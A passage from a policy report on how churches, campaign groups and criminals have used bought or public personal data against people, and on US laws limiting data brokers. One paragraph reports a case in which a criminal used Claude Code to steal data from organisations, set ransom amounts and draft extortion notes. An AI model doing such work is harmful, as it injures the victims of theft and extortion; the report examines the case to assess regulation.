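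About 51% of members whose union had last negotiated in 2021 or earlier reported such a clause, compared with 36% of those with contracts from 2024 or 2025. One would expect the reverse if unions were responding to the spread of AI. Members with a clause were more likely to say that they understood the monitoring and had a say in workplace technology, but unions that are good at involving members may also be better at negotiating these clauses.

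Workers who are monitored more are not necessarily better protected by union contracts. Retail workers report above-average monitoring, yet retail is one of the sectors where union members least often report a contract clause covering it, and most American workers have no union. SB 947 gives Californian unions something new to bargain with, because a union contract can waive the law. The waiver must be explicit, and the contract must itself protect workers from algorithmic management.

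## What have churches, campaign groups and criminals done with personal data?

No one has surveyed churches, campaign groups or criminals about how they watch people, as the OECD did with managers. The evidence consists of individual cases, mostly American, that came to light because the watchers published their findings, an insider talked, or somebody went to court. Few of the accounts are complete, and they often omit the price of the data and the name of the seller.

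### A priest's phone

Monsignor Jeffrey Burrill resigned as general secretary of the US Conference of Catholic Bishops on 20 July 2021, after The Pillar, a Catholic newsletter, warned the conference that it was about to publish a report on him. He was the most senior American cleric who was not a bishop, and he had helped coordinate the bishops' response to the sexual abuse scandals of 2018. The report, *USCCB gen sec Burrill resigns after sexual misconduct allegations* (2021), linked him to a phone that had sent signals from Grindr, a dating app used mainly by gay men, almost daily during parts of 2018, 2019 and 2020. It also placed the phone at gay bars and at a bathhouse in Las Vegas.

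The Pillar, a newsletter, had obtained two 26-week batches of commercial app data and hired a consulting firm to authenticate them. It did not disclose the vendor or the price. The records contained device codes but no names. The Pillar attributed one device to Burrill because it kept appearing at his workplace, his residence, meetings he attended and his family's homes. The Pillar did not mention AI, and matching the device to him did not require it.

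Burrill has since confirmed in a court declaration that he used Grindr, perhaps as early as 2012. The data shows when and where someone had a dating app open, as Boorstein and Kelly (2023) pointed out in the Washington Post, but it cannot show that a conversation or a meeting took place. The charge of "serial sexual misconduct" was therefore an inference, and Burrill's lawyers call the claims about him false and lurid. The Pillar said it had no evidence that he had been in contact with minors, although much of its article was about priests who had used such apps to abuse them.

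Burrill's exposure was part of a larger project. Boorstein and Kelly found that a Denver nonprofit, Catholic Laity and Clergy for Renewal, had spent at least $4 million to identify priests who used dating apps and report them to their bishops. Its data covered 2018 to 2021 and came mostly from Grindr. The group told bishops that it got the data from brokers, who had obtained it from advertising exchanges. It compared the phones' locations with those of church residences, workplaces and seminaries. According to an audio recording of its president, Jayd Henricks, it then relied on the bishops, who could discipline the priests, to help match phones to people, since the bishops knew where their priests and seminarians had been.

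The group approached more than a dozen bishops, and the project continued for at least a year after Burrill resigned. Nobody has established whether any other priest lost a post because of it. One person familiar with the project told the reporters that some men might miss promotions or end up in early retirement without knowing why.

In *Working for Church Renewal*, Henricks (2023) defends the project as a service to the Church. The group formed after the scandal over Theodore McCarrick, a cardinal who had abused young men for decades, and Henricks says it wanted to help bishops spot such dangers early. It also studied why Catholics leave the Church and whether seminarians benefit from a year without technology. Henricks says the group took care to obey the law, including privacy law, and had a policy of reporting any crime to the police. He says it showed its findings only to "a handful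 of rectors and bishops". He describes the material as "publicly available data, bought in the ordinary way". He is using "public" in the broad sense that US intelligence agencies use, because no parishioner could have looked up a priest's movements.

The project's defenders also argue that a priest's promise of celibacy is a public act. The Rev. Gerald Murray, a canon lawyer in New York, told the reporters that Burrill's prominence essentially removed his right to privacy on this matter. Another canon lawyer, Jennifer Haselberger, replied that merely having Grindr on a phone breaks no church law. The Evangelist's *A question of ethics* takes up a separate complaint, that covert collection of this kind may have broken the written codes of both the Society of Professional Journalists and the Catholic Media Association.

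The argument from public office has some force in Burrill's case, because his job included child protection policy. It has much less for seminarians and parish priests, who held no such office. The argument from abuse is weaker still because, by Henricks's own account, the group found adults using dating apps but no abuse of minors. Henricks says the group was concerned with gay and straight clergy alike, but people who knew the project told the reporters that its organisers were focused on gay priests.

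Burrill sued Grindr in July 2024 after the company declined to pay him $5 million, according to *A priest sues Grindr after he was outed, his lawsuit says* (Melnick, 2024). The suit alleges that Grindr sold his data and that the Denver group bought it and gave it to the newsletter. Henricks denies the last step, but Boorstein and Kelly's sources, and his own comments on the recording, indicate that some of the men behind the project were involved in the exposure. Neither the newsletter nor the nonprofit is a defendant.

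The priest's suit against Grindr has not tested any of this. In *Tentative Ruling* (Tamzarian, 2025), the Los Angeles judge found that everyone who opens a Grindr account must accept terms that send disputes to a private arbitrator. On 22 April 2025, the judge granted Grindr's request for arbitration and put the court case on hold without deciding whether the company had sold any data, according to *Catholic priest ordered to arbitrate claims against gay dating app Grindr* (2025). No result of the arbitration has become public.

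Grindr said in 2021 that it did "not believe" it was the source, and it says it stopped sharing locations with advertising partners in early 2020. It had shared them before then. Associated Press' *Priest outed via Grindr app highlights rampant data tracking* reports that Norway's data protection authority found the app had passed GPS positions, profile details and the fact that someone used Grindr to several advertising firms without valid consent. The authority proposed a fine of 100 million kroner, about $11.7 million, and later reduced it to 65 million. *Grindr pays £26m to settle UK claim over alleged HIV data sharing* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Grindr agreed in 2026 to pay £26 million to 12,000 claimants, without admitting liability, in a separate British case over the alleged sharing of users' HIV status. All these actions were against Grindr, not the people who bought and used the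 data.

### Phones near clinics

Near Intelligence, a location broker based in India, claimed to hold data on 1.6 billion people. The Veritas Society, a nonprofit set up by the anti-abortion group Wisconsin Right to Life, hired an advertising agency, Recrue Media, which used Near's service to send anti-abortion messages to people who had visited clinics. The campaign ran from November 2019 to the summer of 2022. Wyden (2024), a letter from the senator to two federal regulators, describes his staff's interviews with both companies. Recrue's co-founder said the agency had targeted visitors to 600 Planned Parenthood locations in 48 states. EPIC's *Data Broker Helped Anti-Abortion Group Target Planned Parenthood Visitors, Wyden Letter Reveals* (2024) calls it apparently the largest publicly known campaign of its kind.

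The Veritas Society said on its website that it had delivered 14.3 million ads in Wisconsin in 2020. The state has about six million people, and few of them visit an abortion clinic in any year, so either the same phones received many ads or the society was exaggerating its reach.

Targeting the visitors did not require knowing their names. Near's chief privacy officer told Wyden's staff that the data on Americans was obtained without their consent, and that until the summer of 2022 no technical control stopped a customer from targeting visitors to a clinic. Some of the data came through OpenX and Smaato. The Norwegian regulator found that Grindr had shared data with both firms. The letter does not mention AI or what the society paid.

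The harm is harder to establish than in Burrill's case. *Wyden Reveals Phone Data Used to Target Abortion Misinformation* (Office of Senator Ron Wyden, 2024) describes the ads as misinformation, but no visitor is known to have been named, and nobody has measured whether the ads changed anyone's decision. A clinic visit can reveal more private information than a visit to a car showroom, although a defender could say that the group had a legal message and was advertising as car dealers do to visitors of rival showrooms. After the Supreme Court allowed states to ban abortion in June 2022, a list of phones seen at clinics could also have interested a prosecutor, and Near was already selling location data to a defence contractor.

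The legal response came through Near's bankruptcy. Wyden asked the FTC to have the American data destroyed so that no new owner could exploit it. The court order did less, restricting the use and sale of location data from sensitive places, including clinics and houses of worship. Any buyer of the data must keep a list of such places and monitor its own compliance, according to The Markup's *What Happens to Your Sensitive Data When a Data Broker Goes Bankrupt?* (2024). The order binds whoever holds Near's files but does not penalise the Veritas Society or its agency.

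### Two thousand "mules"

True the Vote, a conservative activist group in Texas, paid $2 million for phone-location data from five swing states in the weeks around the 2020 presidential election. It looked for phones that had been near ten or more ballot drop boxes and five or more nonprofit organisations, and reported finding about 2,000. Dinesh D'Souza's film *2000 Mules*, released in May 2022, presented the phones' owners as paid criminals who had stuffed the boxes with illegal votes. The film made over $9 million, and True the Vote was entitled to a tenth of the proceeds.

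The rule was a poor test of ballot fraud. FactCheck.org's *Evidence Gaps in '2000 Mules'* cites experts who said phone positions are generally accurate only to about 40 feet, which is too imprecise to distinguish someone posting a ballot from someone walking past. According to the court record, True the Vote's analysis counted phones within "a couple hundred feet". Delivery drivers and election workers would pass many drop boxes in a few weeks. One Pennsylvania state senator thought he had probably been counted several times, because he attended rallies at drop boxes, visited nonprofits and carried several connected devices. The group had no confirmed cases to check its rule against, and even a good rule produces mostly wrong matches when searching millions of phones for something rare. Georgia's state investigators saw the data in 2021 and called it "curious", but said it did not amount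 to probable cause.

Mark Andrews, a voter in Gwinnett County, Georgia, was the person the film harmed most visibly, though he was not in the phone data. The film shows surveillance footage of him putting five ballots in a drop box while D'Souza says, "What you are seeing is a crime." The ballots were his own and those of his wife and three adult children, and delivering them was legal in Georgia. The *Opinion and Order* (2025) of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Georgia records that no defendant had evidence that he was paid, visited a nonprofit to collect ballots, or went to any drop box more than once. The film blurred his face, but several programmes on which True the Vote's leaders appeared showed it unblurred, and some also showed his number plate.

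D'Souza apologised in December 2024, saying True the Vote had assured his team that everyone in the footage had made at least ten visits to drop boxes. According to *Creator of '2000 Mules' apologizes to Georgia man falsely accused* (Brumback, 2024), True the Vote replied that Andrews had never been part of its phone study and that it had told D'Souza's team so. Whichever account is right, nobody had matched Andrews's phone to anything. The location data made an unrelated video look like proof. Any false matches in the usual sense would be among the 2,000 phone owners, whom True the Vote has never publicly identified. D'Souza and True the Vote still stand by the film's central claim.

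In this case the law did reach the people who had used the data, though for what they said about Andrews and not for buying or analysing the records. The film's publisher, Salem Media, withdrew it and apologised in May 2024. In September 2025 the judge let the case go to trial on defamation and on the Ku Klux Klan Act, an 1871 law against conspiracies to intimidate voters. Andrews's lawyers say in Protect Democracy's *Court affirms core claims in Andrews v. D’Souza* (2025) that the judge also ruled that the statements about him were false. True the Vote was no longer a defendant from that November. D'Souza settled on the eve of the trial, on terms that remain secret, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Filmmaker Dinesh D’Souza settles defamation case with Gwinnett man* (2026). WSB-TV (2026) reported that the court cancelled the trial on 30 July 2026 and dismissed the case for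 good, almost four years after Andrews sued.

### Putting names to faces

Activists of very different politics have used face recognition to name people in public footage. After the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021, volunteers who called themselves Sedition Hunters went through photographs and videos, some using face-search tools, and passed names to the FBI. Many of the people they identified were later convicted, though President Trump pardoned nearly all the convicted rioters in 2025. In the first days after the attack, amateurs wrongly accused a retired Chicago firefighter of throwing a fire extinguisher at police, when he had been at home in Chicago. The FBI charged a different retired firefighter, from Pennsylvania.

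In early 2025 a woman attended a rally against Israel in New York with only her eyes visible between a mask and a headscarf. Within days, photographs of her whole face circulated online with her name and employer. A private company said its face-recognition software had identified her. At the time, other pro-Israel activists were compiling names of foreign protesters and sending them to the Trump administration, hoping it would deport them. These lists could save the government the work of identifying the protesters itself.

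Activists have also used AI to try to identify immigration officers. Dominick Skinner, an activist based in the Netherlands, told Politico in August 2025 that his volunteers had named at least 20 masked ICE officers, using software that generated a picture of the whole face and then searched for similar photographs. Because the mask hides part of the face, the generated picture is partly invented. In January 2026, after an ICE officer shot and killed Renee Good in Minneapolis, people online circulated AI-generated images of him without his mask, along with the wrong name. That name belonged to people including a gun-shop owner in Missouri and the publisher of Minneapolis's main newspaper, who both had to deal with the accusation. Reporters identified the officer from court records.

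All three groups would describe this as accountability. The Capitol volunteers have the strongest case, since the people they were looking for had been filmed taking part in a crime, and the FBI and the courts could check each name before anyone was punished. Skinner's supporters argue that people cannot file complaints against officers who wear masks to make arrests, and that the public is entitled to know who those officers are. The government replies that naming the officers exposes them and their families to attack. The woman at the rally held no public office, and nobody had accused her of a crime.

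Journalists at L'Echo and netzpolitik.org also identified people from location samples, including senior EU staff. But they did it to show that it was possible, and they asked a colleague to confirm his own location trail. The Pillar used much the same kind of data to publish claims about one man's sex life. Both count as journalism, so calling them journalism does little to show whether either use of the data was justified. It seems more useful to ask whether the person's conduct was public, whether they had power over others, and whether anyone independent checked the match before publication.

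### Fraudsters, a gunman and a cartel

In January 2021 the US Justice Department announced that employees in one unit of the data broker Epsilon had sold lists of likely victims to clients they knew were fraudsters between 2008 and 2017. The clients ran fake sweepstakes, astrology schemes and bogus government grant offers, many aimed at older people. The lists covered more than 30 million consumers.

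The fraudsters bought names and addresses from Epsilon, so they did not need to re-identify anyone. Epsilon's software compared a client's past customers with everyone else in its database to predict who was most likely to respond. A list of people who had already fallen for one scheme could therefore yield a much longer list of promising targets. Marketers have used this kind of statistical modelling for decades, and it counts as AI-enabled surveillance only on a broad definition.

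Epsilon agreed to pay $150 million, including $127.5 million for victims, in return for a deferred prosecution, under which the government would drop the charge if the company kept to the terms. A jury later convicted two former employees. The charge was conspiracy to commit mail and wire fraud, so the case depended on proof that staff knew what their customers were doing. A broker that sold the same lists without asking how they would be used would have been much harder to prosecute.

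In June 2025 a gunman killed the Minnesota legislator Melissa Hortman and her husband at home, and wounded another legislator, John Hoffman, and his wife. According to the FBI's affidavit, Vance Boelter, the man charged, had notebooks with the names of dozens of officials and a list of 11 people-search services. These websites compile addresses, phone numbers and relatives' names from public records and data brokers' files. Some are free, and others cost a few dollars.

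The affidavit is good evidence that he had researched such services, but it does not establish that they led him to the two houses. News reports at the time said that Hortman's address had been on her campaign website and Hoffman's on an official page, so removing the legislators from every people-search site might not have protected them. But the services make it much easier to find people who have never published their address, including those who have moved to get away from someone. Alvaro Bedoya, a privacy lawyer then at Georgetown University, told the Associated Press in 2021 that many abuse victims take great care to prevent their abusers from finding them again. As a congressional staffer in 2012, he had worked on a bill, which never passed, to ban apps that secretly track a phone for an abuser.

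Organised criminals can do far more with personal data than a stalker can. A June 2025 audit by the Justice Department's inspector general, on how the FBI protects itself from pervasive surveillance technology, described a 2018 case in Mexico City. A hacker working for the Sinaloa drug cartel watched people going in and out of the US embassy and picked out an FBI official stationed there. The hacker used the official's phone number to get call records and location data, and the city's camera network to follow the official and identify the people the official met. According to the FBI, the cartel used the information to intimidate and, in some cases, kill potential sources and cooperating witnesses.

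The published audit does not explain how the hacker obtained the phone records or accessed the cameras, what the cartel paid, or whether facial recognition was involved. The case is the strongest evidence that groups other than states can combine phone records with city-wide cameras, although the cartel depended on a network the city had built. It is also the clearest example of a private group's surveillance leading to several deaths.

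Evidence of criminals using language models comes mainly from AI companies' reports on accounts they have banned. In August 2025 Anthropic described a criminal who used its coding agent, Claude Code, to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including hospitals, emergency services and religious institutions, and then threatened to publish it. Claude helped sort the stolen files, decide how much to demand based on the victims' finances, and write the ransom notes. Some demands exceeded $500,000. The same report describes a Russian-speaking criminal who used Claude to analyse browser data stolen by malware and build profiles of the victims.

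This is the kind of work Schneier had in mind, though all of the material was stolen rather than bought. The reports are reliable about the misuse a company noticed, since it holds the logs. But each company chooses which cases to publish, and it cannot see criminals who run open-weight models on their own machines. Many of the reported cases also involve states. The accounts that OpenAI banned in 2025 for seeking help with social-media monitoring tools appeared to be linked mostly to China's government.

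### How many of these cases needed AI?

| Case | Where the data came from | AI's part |
|---|---|---|
| Burrill and the Denver nonprofit | Brokers | None reported |
| Veritas Society | A broker, through an advertising agency | None reported |
| *2000 Mules* | Purchased location data | None reported |
| Capitol rioters | Public photographs and video | Face search in some cases |
| Masked protester | Public video | Face recognition |
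| Immigration officers | Public video | Image generation and face search |
| Epsilon's fraudulent clients | A broker | Older predictive modelling |
| Minnesota shootings | Possibly people-search sites | None reported |
| Sinaloa cartel | Phone records and city cameras | None reported |
| Extortion with Claude | Stolen files | A language model did much of the work |

Modern AI clearly played a part in four of the ten cases, and none of those four relied on data from a broker. The cases that did rely on brokers used device codes, maps and, at Epsilon, a conventional statistical model. That is unsurprising, since location trails were easy to analyse before language models existed.

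The pattern may not last. Most of the bought data dates from before 2023, when no AI model could have run such a project by itself. The Denver group spent its $4 million over several years, and its tax filings list salaries, lawyers' fees and "data and computing" among the main costs. An AI agent could now do some of the staff's work, but the group would still have to buy the data and get the bishops to talk.

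These ten cases show that private groups can do all these things, and that the results have included lost careers, false accusations and deaths. They don't show how often this happens, because they include only cases that became public. The Pillar and D'Souza published their findings themselves. Prosecutors and reporters with sources inside the trade exposed Epsilon and Near, and an AI company found the extortionist through its own monitoring. A group that acts on its findings quietly will usually not be exposed in any of these ways. Bennett Cyphers of EFF told Boorstein and Kelly in 2023 that Burrill's was the first case he had heard of in which a private group bought commercial data and used it against one particular person. Such cases may have been rare until then. But the Denver group had meant to keep its work private, and a priest whom a bishop passed over because of it would not have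 known to report it.

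## Which laws limit the sale of personal data, and do they work?

A sale rule is a law that limits who may sell personal data, which data they may sell, or to whom. Its main advantage is that a regulator does not have to find the buyers. Nobody could list every landlord, campaign group and private investigator who might want a file of phone locations, but there are far fewer sellers. California's data broker registry had just over 650 firms by October 2026. If the law stops those firms from selling a woman's location, her former husband cannot buy it from them, even if the regulator has never heard of him.

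Laws that limit the sale of personal data don't cover data that can be obtained without buying it, such as an employer's own logs or the public sources that the AI agent used to write dossiers for about $100 each. These laws matter most for phone locations and the profiles that brokers assemble, because a small group can't easily collect either itself.

Nearly all the laws written specifically for data brokers are American. Gueorguieva and colleagues note that the EU's data protection law does not treat brokers as a separate category. It covers selling and using data together.

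### One request to every broker

California first relied on people contacting brokers one at a time. The California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA), passed in 2018, gave residents six rights, including the rights to see their data, have it deleted and stop its sale. In 2025 Gueorguieva and colleagues examined how 250 brokers handled such requests, and weighted the results to represent all 522 brokers then on the state's registry. They found that 43% of brokers were missing a way to exercise at least one of the six rights, and 37% demanded proof of identity where the law forbids it. One opt-out form required eight CAPTCHAs in a row.

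The study's finding that only 9% of the 522 brokers fully complied refers only to the duty to publish how many requests of each kind they received and how they dealt with them. After the July 2025 deadline, 45% of brokers had published nothing, probably in large part because the law sets no fine for this. Brokers that did publish reported fulfilling more than 80% of most kinds of request, so people who got a request through may often have succeeded. But the median broker reported only 3,268 requests in 2024, and many brokers' totals include people outside California.

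The Delete Act of 2023 replaced this with a single deletion request to every registered broker, through a state website called the Delete Request and Opt-out Platform (DROP). A resident enters details such as a name, email address and phone number, and DROP converts them into scrambled codes. Each broker scrambles its own records the same way and compares the two lists, so it learns only about people it already has on file.

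Since 1 August 2026 brokers have had to check the platform at least every 45 days and delete what they hold on anyone who has signed up, including inferences. They must also tell their contractors to delete the data, and they must keep deleting whatever they gather later and not sell new data about that person. A broker that cannot verify a request must still stop selling that person's data.

More than 550,000 people had signed up by the beginning of October, according to the *DROP FAQ* (2026) from CalPrivacy (formerly the California Privacy Protection Agency), which enforces the Act. About 300,000 had signed up by mid-July, according to ABC7's *California's Delete Act forces brokers to erase personal data starting Aug. 1* (2026). The October total is only about 1.4% of Californians, but it means every broker now faces some 170 times as many requests as the median broker reported for 2024.

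CalPrivacy also reports that 99% of these people have had data deleted by at least one broker, and 70% by 100 or more. These figures cover roughly the first two months and are based on the brokers' own reports. The independent audits that the Act requires do not start until 2028. Journalists may have evidence before then, since The Markup's *Californians can protect their personal data with one click* (2026) asked readers in June to help test whether brokers comply.

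Deletion by 100 brokers could greatly help someone hiding from an abuser, although the abuser may use the one broker that keeps the record. A file that lacks 1.4% of Californians is almost as useful as a complete one to someone who wants to know who visits a particular clinic. DROP also works only for people who think of using it, and the priests whose phones the Denver group studied had no idea that anyone was looking.

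A broker of phone-location data that holds only advertising IDs and coordinates cannot match a DROP request to a phone unless the person has also entered the phone's advertising ID. DROP makes that field optional, and most people have probably never looked up theirs. Anyone who resets the ID would need to enter the new one.

Governor Gavin Newsom signed changes to the Act in September 2026. California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 883* (2026) shortens the 45-day cycle to 30 days. From July 2027 it also requires the authorities to tell judges and elected officials about DROP, and lets public lawyers sue brokers for damages on behalf of these officials. An earlier version would have let the officials sue for themselves, according to California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 883 (Lowenthal)* (2026). Other Californians can only complain to CalPrivacy, because the Act gives them no right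 to sue.

### What the fines cost

Between October 2024 and January 2026, CalPrivacy brought nine cases against data brokers for failing to register, according to Loeb & Loeb's *CPPA Acts to Enforce Against Data Brokers Failure to Register* (2026). Rutan & Tucker's *California Data Broker Developments* describes three more from August and September 2026. Metaverse Law's *CalPrivacy’s Data Broker Enforcement Strike Force* covers the case against ROR Partners. The table shows five of the twelve.

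| Company | What it sold | Amount | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROR Partners | Audience lists built from data on over 262 million Americans | $56,600 | Not registered |
| Datamasters | Personal information about Californians | $45,000, and a ban on selling it | Not registered |
| LocateSmarter | Names, phone numbers and Social Security numbers, for investigations and identity checks | $116,490 | Not registered, and unlawful obstacles to opting out |
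| Cybba | Location, internet activity and inferences, for advertising | $52,400 | Registered late |
| SalesIntel | Business contacts | $36,400 | Registered late |

LocateSmarter required people to give the last four digits of their Social Security number before it would stop selling their data. That and related violations accounted for $79,890 of its penalty, compared with $30,600 for failing to register, according to Frankfurt Kurnit's *California's DROP Era Enforcement Begins*.

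The fine for not registering is $200 a day, or $73,000 a year. In the compliance study, the brokers that published no figures had an average annual income of more than $94 million. A few very large firms may inflate that average, but the fine is a minor expense for any broker near that size.

Failing to delete could cost far more, because the $200 a day then applies to each request. In theory, a broker that ignored all 550,000 requests would owe $110 million a day. Robin Feldman, a law professor at UC Law San Francisco, told ABC7 that brokers who don't register still have to delete. None of the five cases in the table involved a failure to delete, so nobody yet knows how close to the theoretical maximum CalPrivacy would go. The industry has asked CalPrivacy to limit enforcement during the first year, according to Cybersecurity Law Report's *Steps to Address California’s Intricate DROP Mandates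 As Data Broker Cases Grow*.

### Banning the sale of sensitive data

A ban on selling certain kinds of data protects even people who have never heard of data brokers. Maryland has the strictest ban, which took effect on 1 October 2025. Bloomberg Law's *Maryland Ban on Personal Data Sales Creates Stricter Compliance* (2025) explains that a business may not sell sensitive data, even with the person's consent, unless it can show that the data is integral to a specific service. According to Joffe-Block, the current version of the law bars brokers from collecting or sharing residents' sensitive data, including their locations, except to deliver something the person asked for or to answer certain law-enforcement demands.

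Whether brokers obey the law is in dispute. On 19 August 2026 a coalition of privacy and civil-rights groups filed a complaint with the state's attorney general, naming particular companies. Besides the sales to federal immigration authorities, the groups allege that brokers are still collecting and selling Marylanders' location data. The attorney general's office, which enforces the law, declined to comment to Joffe-Block. The law does not apply to government bodies, so the complaint is about the companies that sell to them. If the groups are right, Maryland's ban has not yet stopped the trade. But these are allegations by campaigners, and one complaint is little evidence of how many other brokers have removed Marylanders from their data.

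Small sellers may fall outside the ban. According to a summary by CCIA (2024), a technology trade association, the law covers businesses that handled the data of at least 35,000 Maryland consumers in the previous year, or at least 10,000 if they made more than 20% of their revenue from selling data. An investigator who sells reports on a few hundred people a year would fall below both thresholds, while a national location broker would easily exceed them.

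Oregon has banned the sale of location data and of minors' data since 1 January 2026. The California Legislature's *AB 1542* would have gone further, banning the sale of sensitive information, including precise location, religious belief, union membership, health, sexual orientation and immigration status. Californians currently have to opt out of such sales. The Network Advertising Initiative, a trade group, asked Governor Newsom to veto the bill, objecting in its own *AB 1542* (2026) that it would ban sales even where people had consented. Newsom vetoed it, calling the "categorical ban" "a step too far", according to Law360's *Calif. Governor Vetoes Broad Ban On Sensitive Data Sales*.

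People often don't know what they are agreeing to in the location trade, as with the speedometer app that EFF tested, which makes the objection about consent weaker there. Maryland's approach is based on the assumption that such consent is worth very little. It also prevents the rare person who understands the terms from accepting them, which seems a small loss for phone locations and perhaps a larger one for other data.

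If every state had had such a ban in 2018, it would probably have covered the sales behind the Denver project, the clinic advertisements and *2000 Mules*, since all three relied on precise phone locations. A ban in one state does much less. JD Supra's *CalPrivacy’s Latest Data Broker Crackdown* notes that California's broker law covers Californians who appear in a national dataset, and that a company that wants to avoid the law needs a reliable way to screen them out. This is difficult when the file contains phone locations without names. To identify a state's residents, the broker has to work out where each phone spends the night, which is the same analysis that makes the data dangerous.

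### Federal cases, one company at a time

The United States has no general federal privacy law. The FTC instead relies on its power to act against unfair or deceptive business practices, and since January 2024 it has obtained orders against several location data brokers, including X-Mode, InMarket, Gravy Analytics and Mobilewalla. Under their orders, Gravy and Mobilewalla may not sell data that shows visits to sensitive places such as clinics, churches and union offices, although Gravy's order has exceptions for national security and law enforcement. Mobilewalla also may no longer keep data from advertising auctions for any purpose other than taking part in them.

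The order against X-Mode is more relevant to private buyers because it requires the company to have procedures to ensure that its customers do not use the data to work out who a particular person is or where they live. X-Mode would probably struggle to check this once a customer has the file, but the order gives it a reason to refuse the most suspicious-looking customers.

Each FTC order binds one company. At this rate the agency would need decades to cover the firms on California's registry, though other brokers may change their behaviour to avoid an order themselves. The FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first offence of this kind, so a broker risks little money by waiting for an order.

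Removing sensitive places from a location file also leaves most of each phone's trail intact, including the home and workplace that usually identify its owner.

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) enforces a specific law that requires phone companies to protect their customers' records, but the law covers only those companies. Until about 2019 the big American carriers sold access to customers' locations through intermediaries. That year a journalist showed that bounty hunters could get this data by paying one $300 to locate a phone. In 2024 the FCC fined the carriers almost $200 million in total, including $57 million for AT&T and $47 million for Verizon. Both companies argued that the FCC had denied them a jury trial. One appeals court threw out AT&T's fine, and another upheld Verizon's.

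The Supreme Court ruled on the two fines in June 2026. The case concerned the FCC's procedure for imposing them, so the ruling does not extend the law to weather apps or advertising firms, which supply most of today's location data.

### Limits on who may buy

The Protecting Americans' Data from Foreign Adversaries Act of 2024 bars data brokers from passing Americans' sensitive data to China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, or to companies those countries control. The FTC enforces it. A separate Justice Department rule, in force since April 2025, also covers Cuba and Venezuela and applies to any American business, not only brokers. It generally covers data only above set amounts, such as the precise locations of more than 1,000 devices, but it covers data on government personnel or sensitive government sites in any amount.

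Enforcement looks weak. EPIC reported in March 2026 that the Justice Department team responsible for the rule had been gutted. Of the 33 brokers that told California they had sold or shared data with foreign actors, five also said they collect precise locations, though two of those five later said their entries were wrong. The Delete Act requires brokers to disclose such sales but does not forbid them, so any penalty would have to come from federal enforcement or another state law.

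These rules do not stop domestic private buyers. The Justice Department treats the locations of 1,001 phones as a security risk if a Chinese company buys them, yet an American campaign group may buy a file on a million phones, as long as it does not pass it on to a restricted buyer. There is a reasonable case for the difference, since a foreign intelligence service can use the data to blackmail soldiers and American courts cannot punish it. Still, the rules show that a government can feasibly make brokers screen buyers for Chinese ownership, so it could also require them to ask what a buyer wants the data for.

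In December 2024 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed a rule that would have treated many data brokers as credit-reporting companies. Covered brokers could have sold data about someone's finances, and often their basic contact details, only to buyers with a purpose listed in the Fair Credit Reporting Act, such as deciding on a loan, a job or an insurance policy. The list does not include curiosity, marketing or revenge. The bureau withdrew the proposal in May 2025. Because the rule was about financial records and identity details, it would not have covered every file of phone locations, but it might have made people-search services much harder to run.

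Congress is unlikely to fill the gap soon. Two general privacy bills have stalled since 2022, partly over whether individuals may sue and whether the federal law should override state ones. House Republicans proposed another in April 2026 that, according to Gueorguieva and colleagues, would override state privacy laws and give people no right to sue. Depending on its final wording, it could replace Maryland's ban and the Delete Act with something weaker. Seventeen state attorneys general have asked Congress for national transparency and accountability standards for brokers, according to a press release from the Maryland Attorney General's Office, although most of the demands it lists concern federal agencies' purchases of data.

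### The industry's case

According to Wikipedia's *Delete Act*, opponents said during California's 2023 debate over the act that it would weaken protection against fraud, which lenders and insurers buy broker data partly to prevent. The Association of National Advertisers said that small businesses and nonprofits would struggle to find customers and donors.

The Act partly addresses the objection about fraud. A broker may keep data that it reasonably needs for certain purposes, such as security, if it does not use the data for anything else, including marketing. The Act also exempts much of the data that federal credit and banking laws already cover. Still, a fraudster can sign up to DROP as easily as anyone else, and a check against a file with less data will catch less fraud, though no one seems to have measured how much less.

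Checking an identity is also hard to separate from finding a person. LocateSmarter sold the same kinds of records for both. A service that can confirm a loan applicant's current address can also reveal the address of someone who has moved to escape a stalker. Limiting the purposes for which brokers may sell records, as the withdrawn federal rule would have done, handles this better than deletion, because banks could still get the records. But the limit only works if brokers check that customers are telling the truth about their purpose.

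Researchers would lose less than advertisers from limits on selling location data. California's privacy law does not restrict aggregate data or data that nobody can reasonably link to a person, so brokers could still sell counts of how many people visited a park or left a city before a storm. Research that tracks individual people's movements would be harder, and a categorical ban on selling precise locations might stop some of it. Legislators could exempt research, but an exemption would also attract buyers who only claim to be researchers.

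### Missing sellers, old copies and public records

Laws limiting data sales can work only on sellers the regulator knows about. When Privacy Rights Clearinghouse compared state registries in April 2025, it found 750 groups of companies, 291 of which had not registered in California. Some may not have needed to, but the count also omits brokers that have registered nowhere. California's registry has since grown from 522 firms to more than 650. The fines may have prompted some of that growth, and CalPrivacy has had a team dedicated to finding unregistered brokers since November 2025. A broker based abroad with no American business to lose has much less reason to register.

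A deletion request does not reach copies that the broker has already sold, because the Delete Act makes brokers pass the request on to their contractors but not to their customers. A campaign group that bought a file in July 2026 could still be analysing it years later, when most of the phones' owners will still live at the same addresses. The FTC tried to deal with this in the Gravy case by making the company tell customers from the previous three years that the data should be deleted or made anonymous, but the order does not bind those customers.

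Another new Californian law, SB 923, should help a little from January 2027. Until then, a business that receives a deletion request can keep any data it obtained from other companies. Under the new law it will have to delete that data too, unless an exemption applies, according to CalPrivacy's *California Expands Privacy Protections by Strengthening Deletion Rights* (2026). But people have to send the request to the business that holds the data, and someone whose record is in a private group's files usually does not know which group to ask.

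California's privacy law exempts public records entirely, because its definition of personal information leaves out publicly available information and truthful, lawfully obtained information about matters of public concern. An address in a property record can therefore stay on a people-search site after its owner has used DROP. The Senate committee's analysis cites the Minnesota shootings as a reason to give officials extra help with deletion requests, but home addresses are among the details that brokers most easily take from public records. A legislator who requests deletion may be removed from files built on app data and purchases while their home address remains easy to find.

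## What law binds a private group that analyses data it has bought?

A use rule limits what someone who already holds personal data may do with it. Unlike a sale rule, it still applies after the data is sold, so it can cover a campaign group that bought its copy years ago. The European Union has a general rule on use, while the United States has a collection of narrow ones.

Suppose a religious association with 300 members and one paid administrator buys a month of location data from 200,000 phones in its city. It also has its members' home addresses, which an AI agent uses to work out which phones are theirs and which members went to a gay bar, an abortion clinic or a rival congregation's hall. The leaders plan to talk privately to those members. The Denver group's project on priests was similar, though nobody has reported that it used AI.

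### Who is responsible under EU law?

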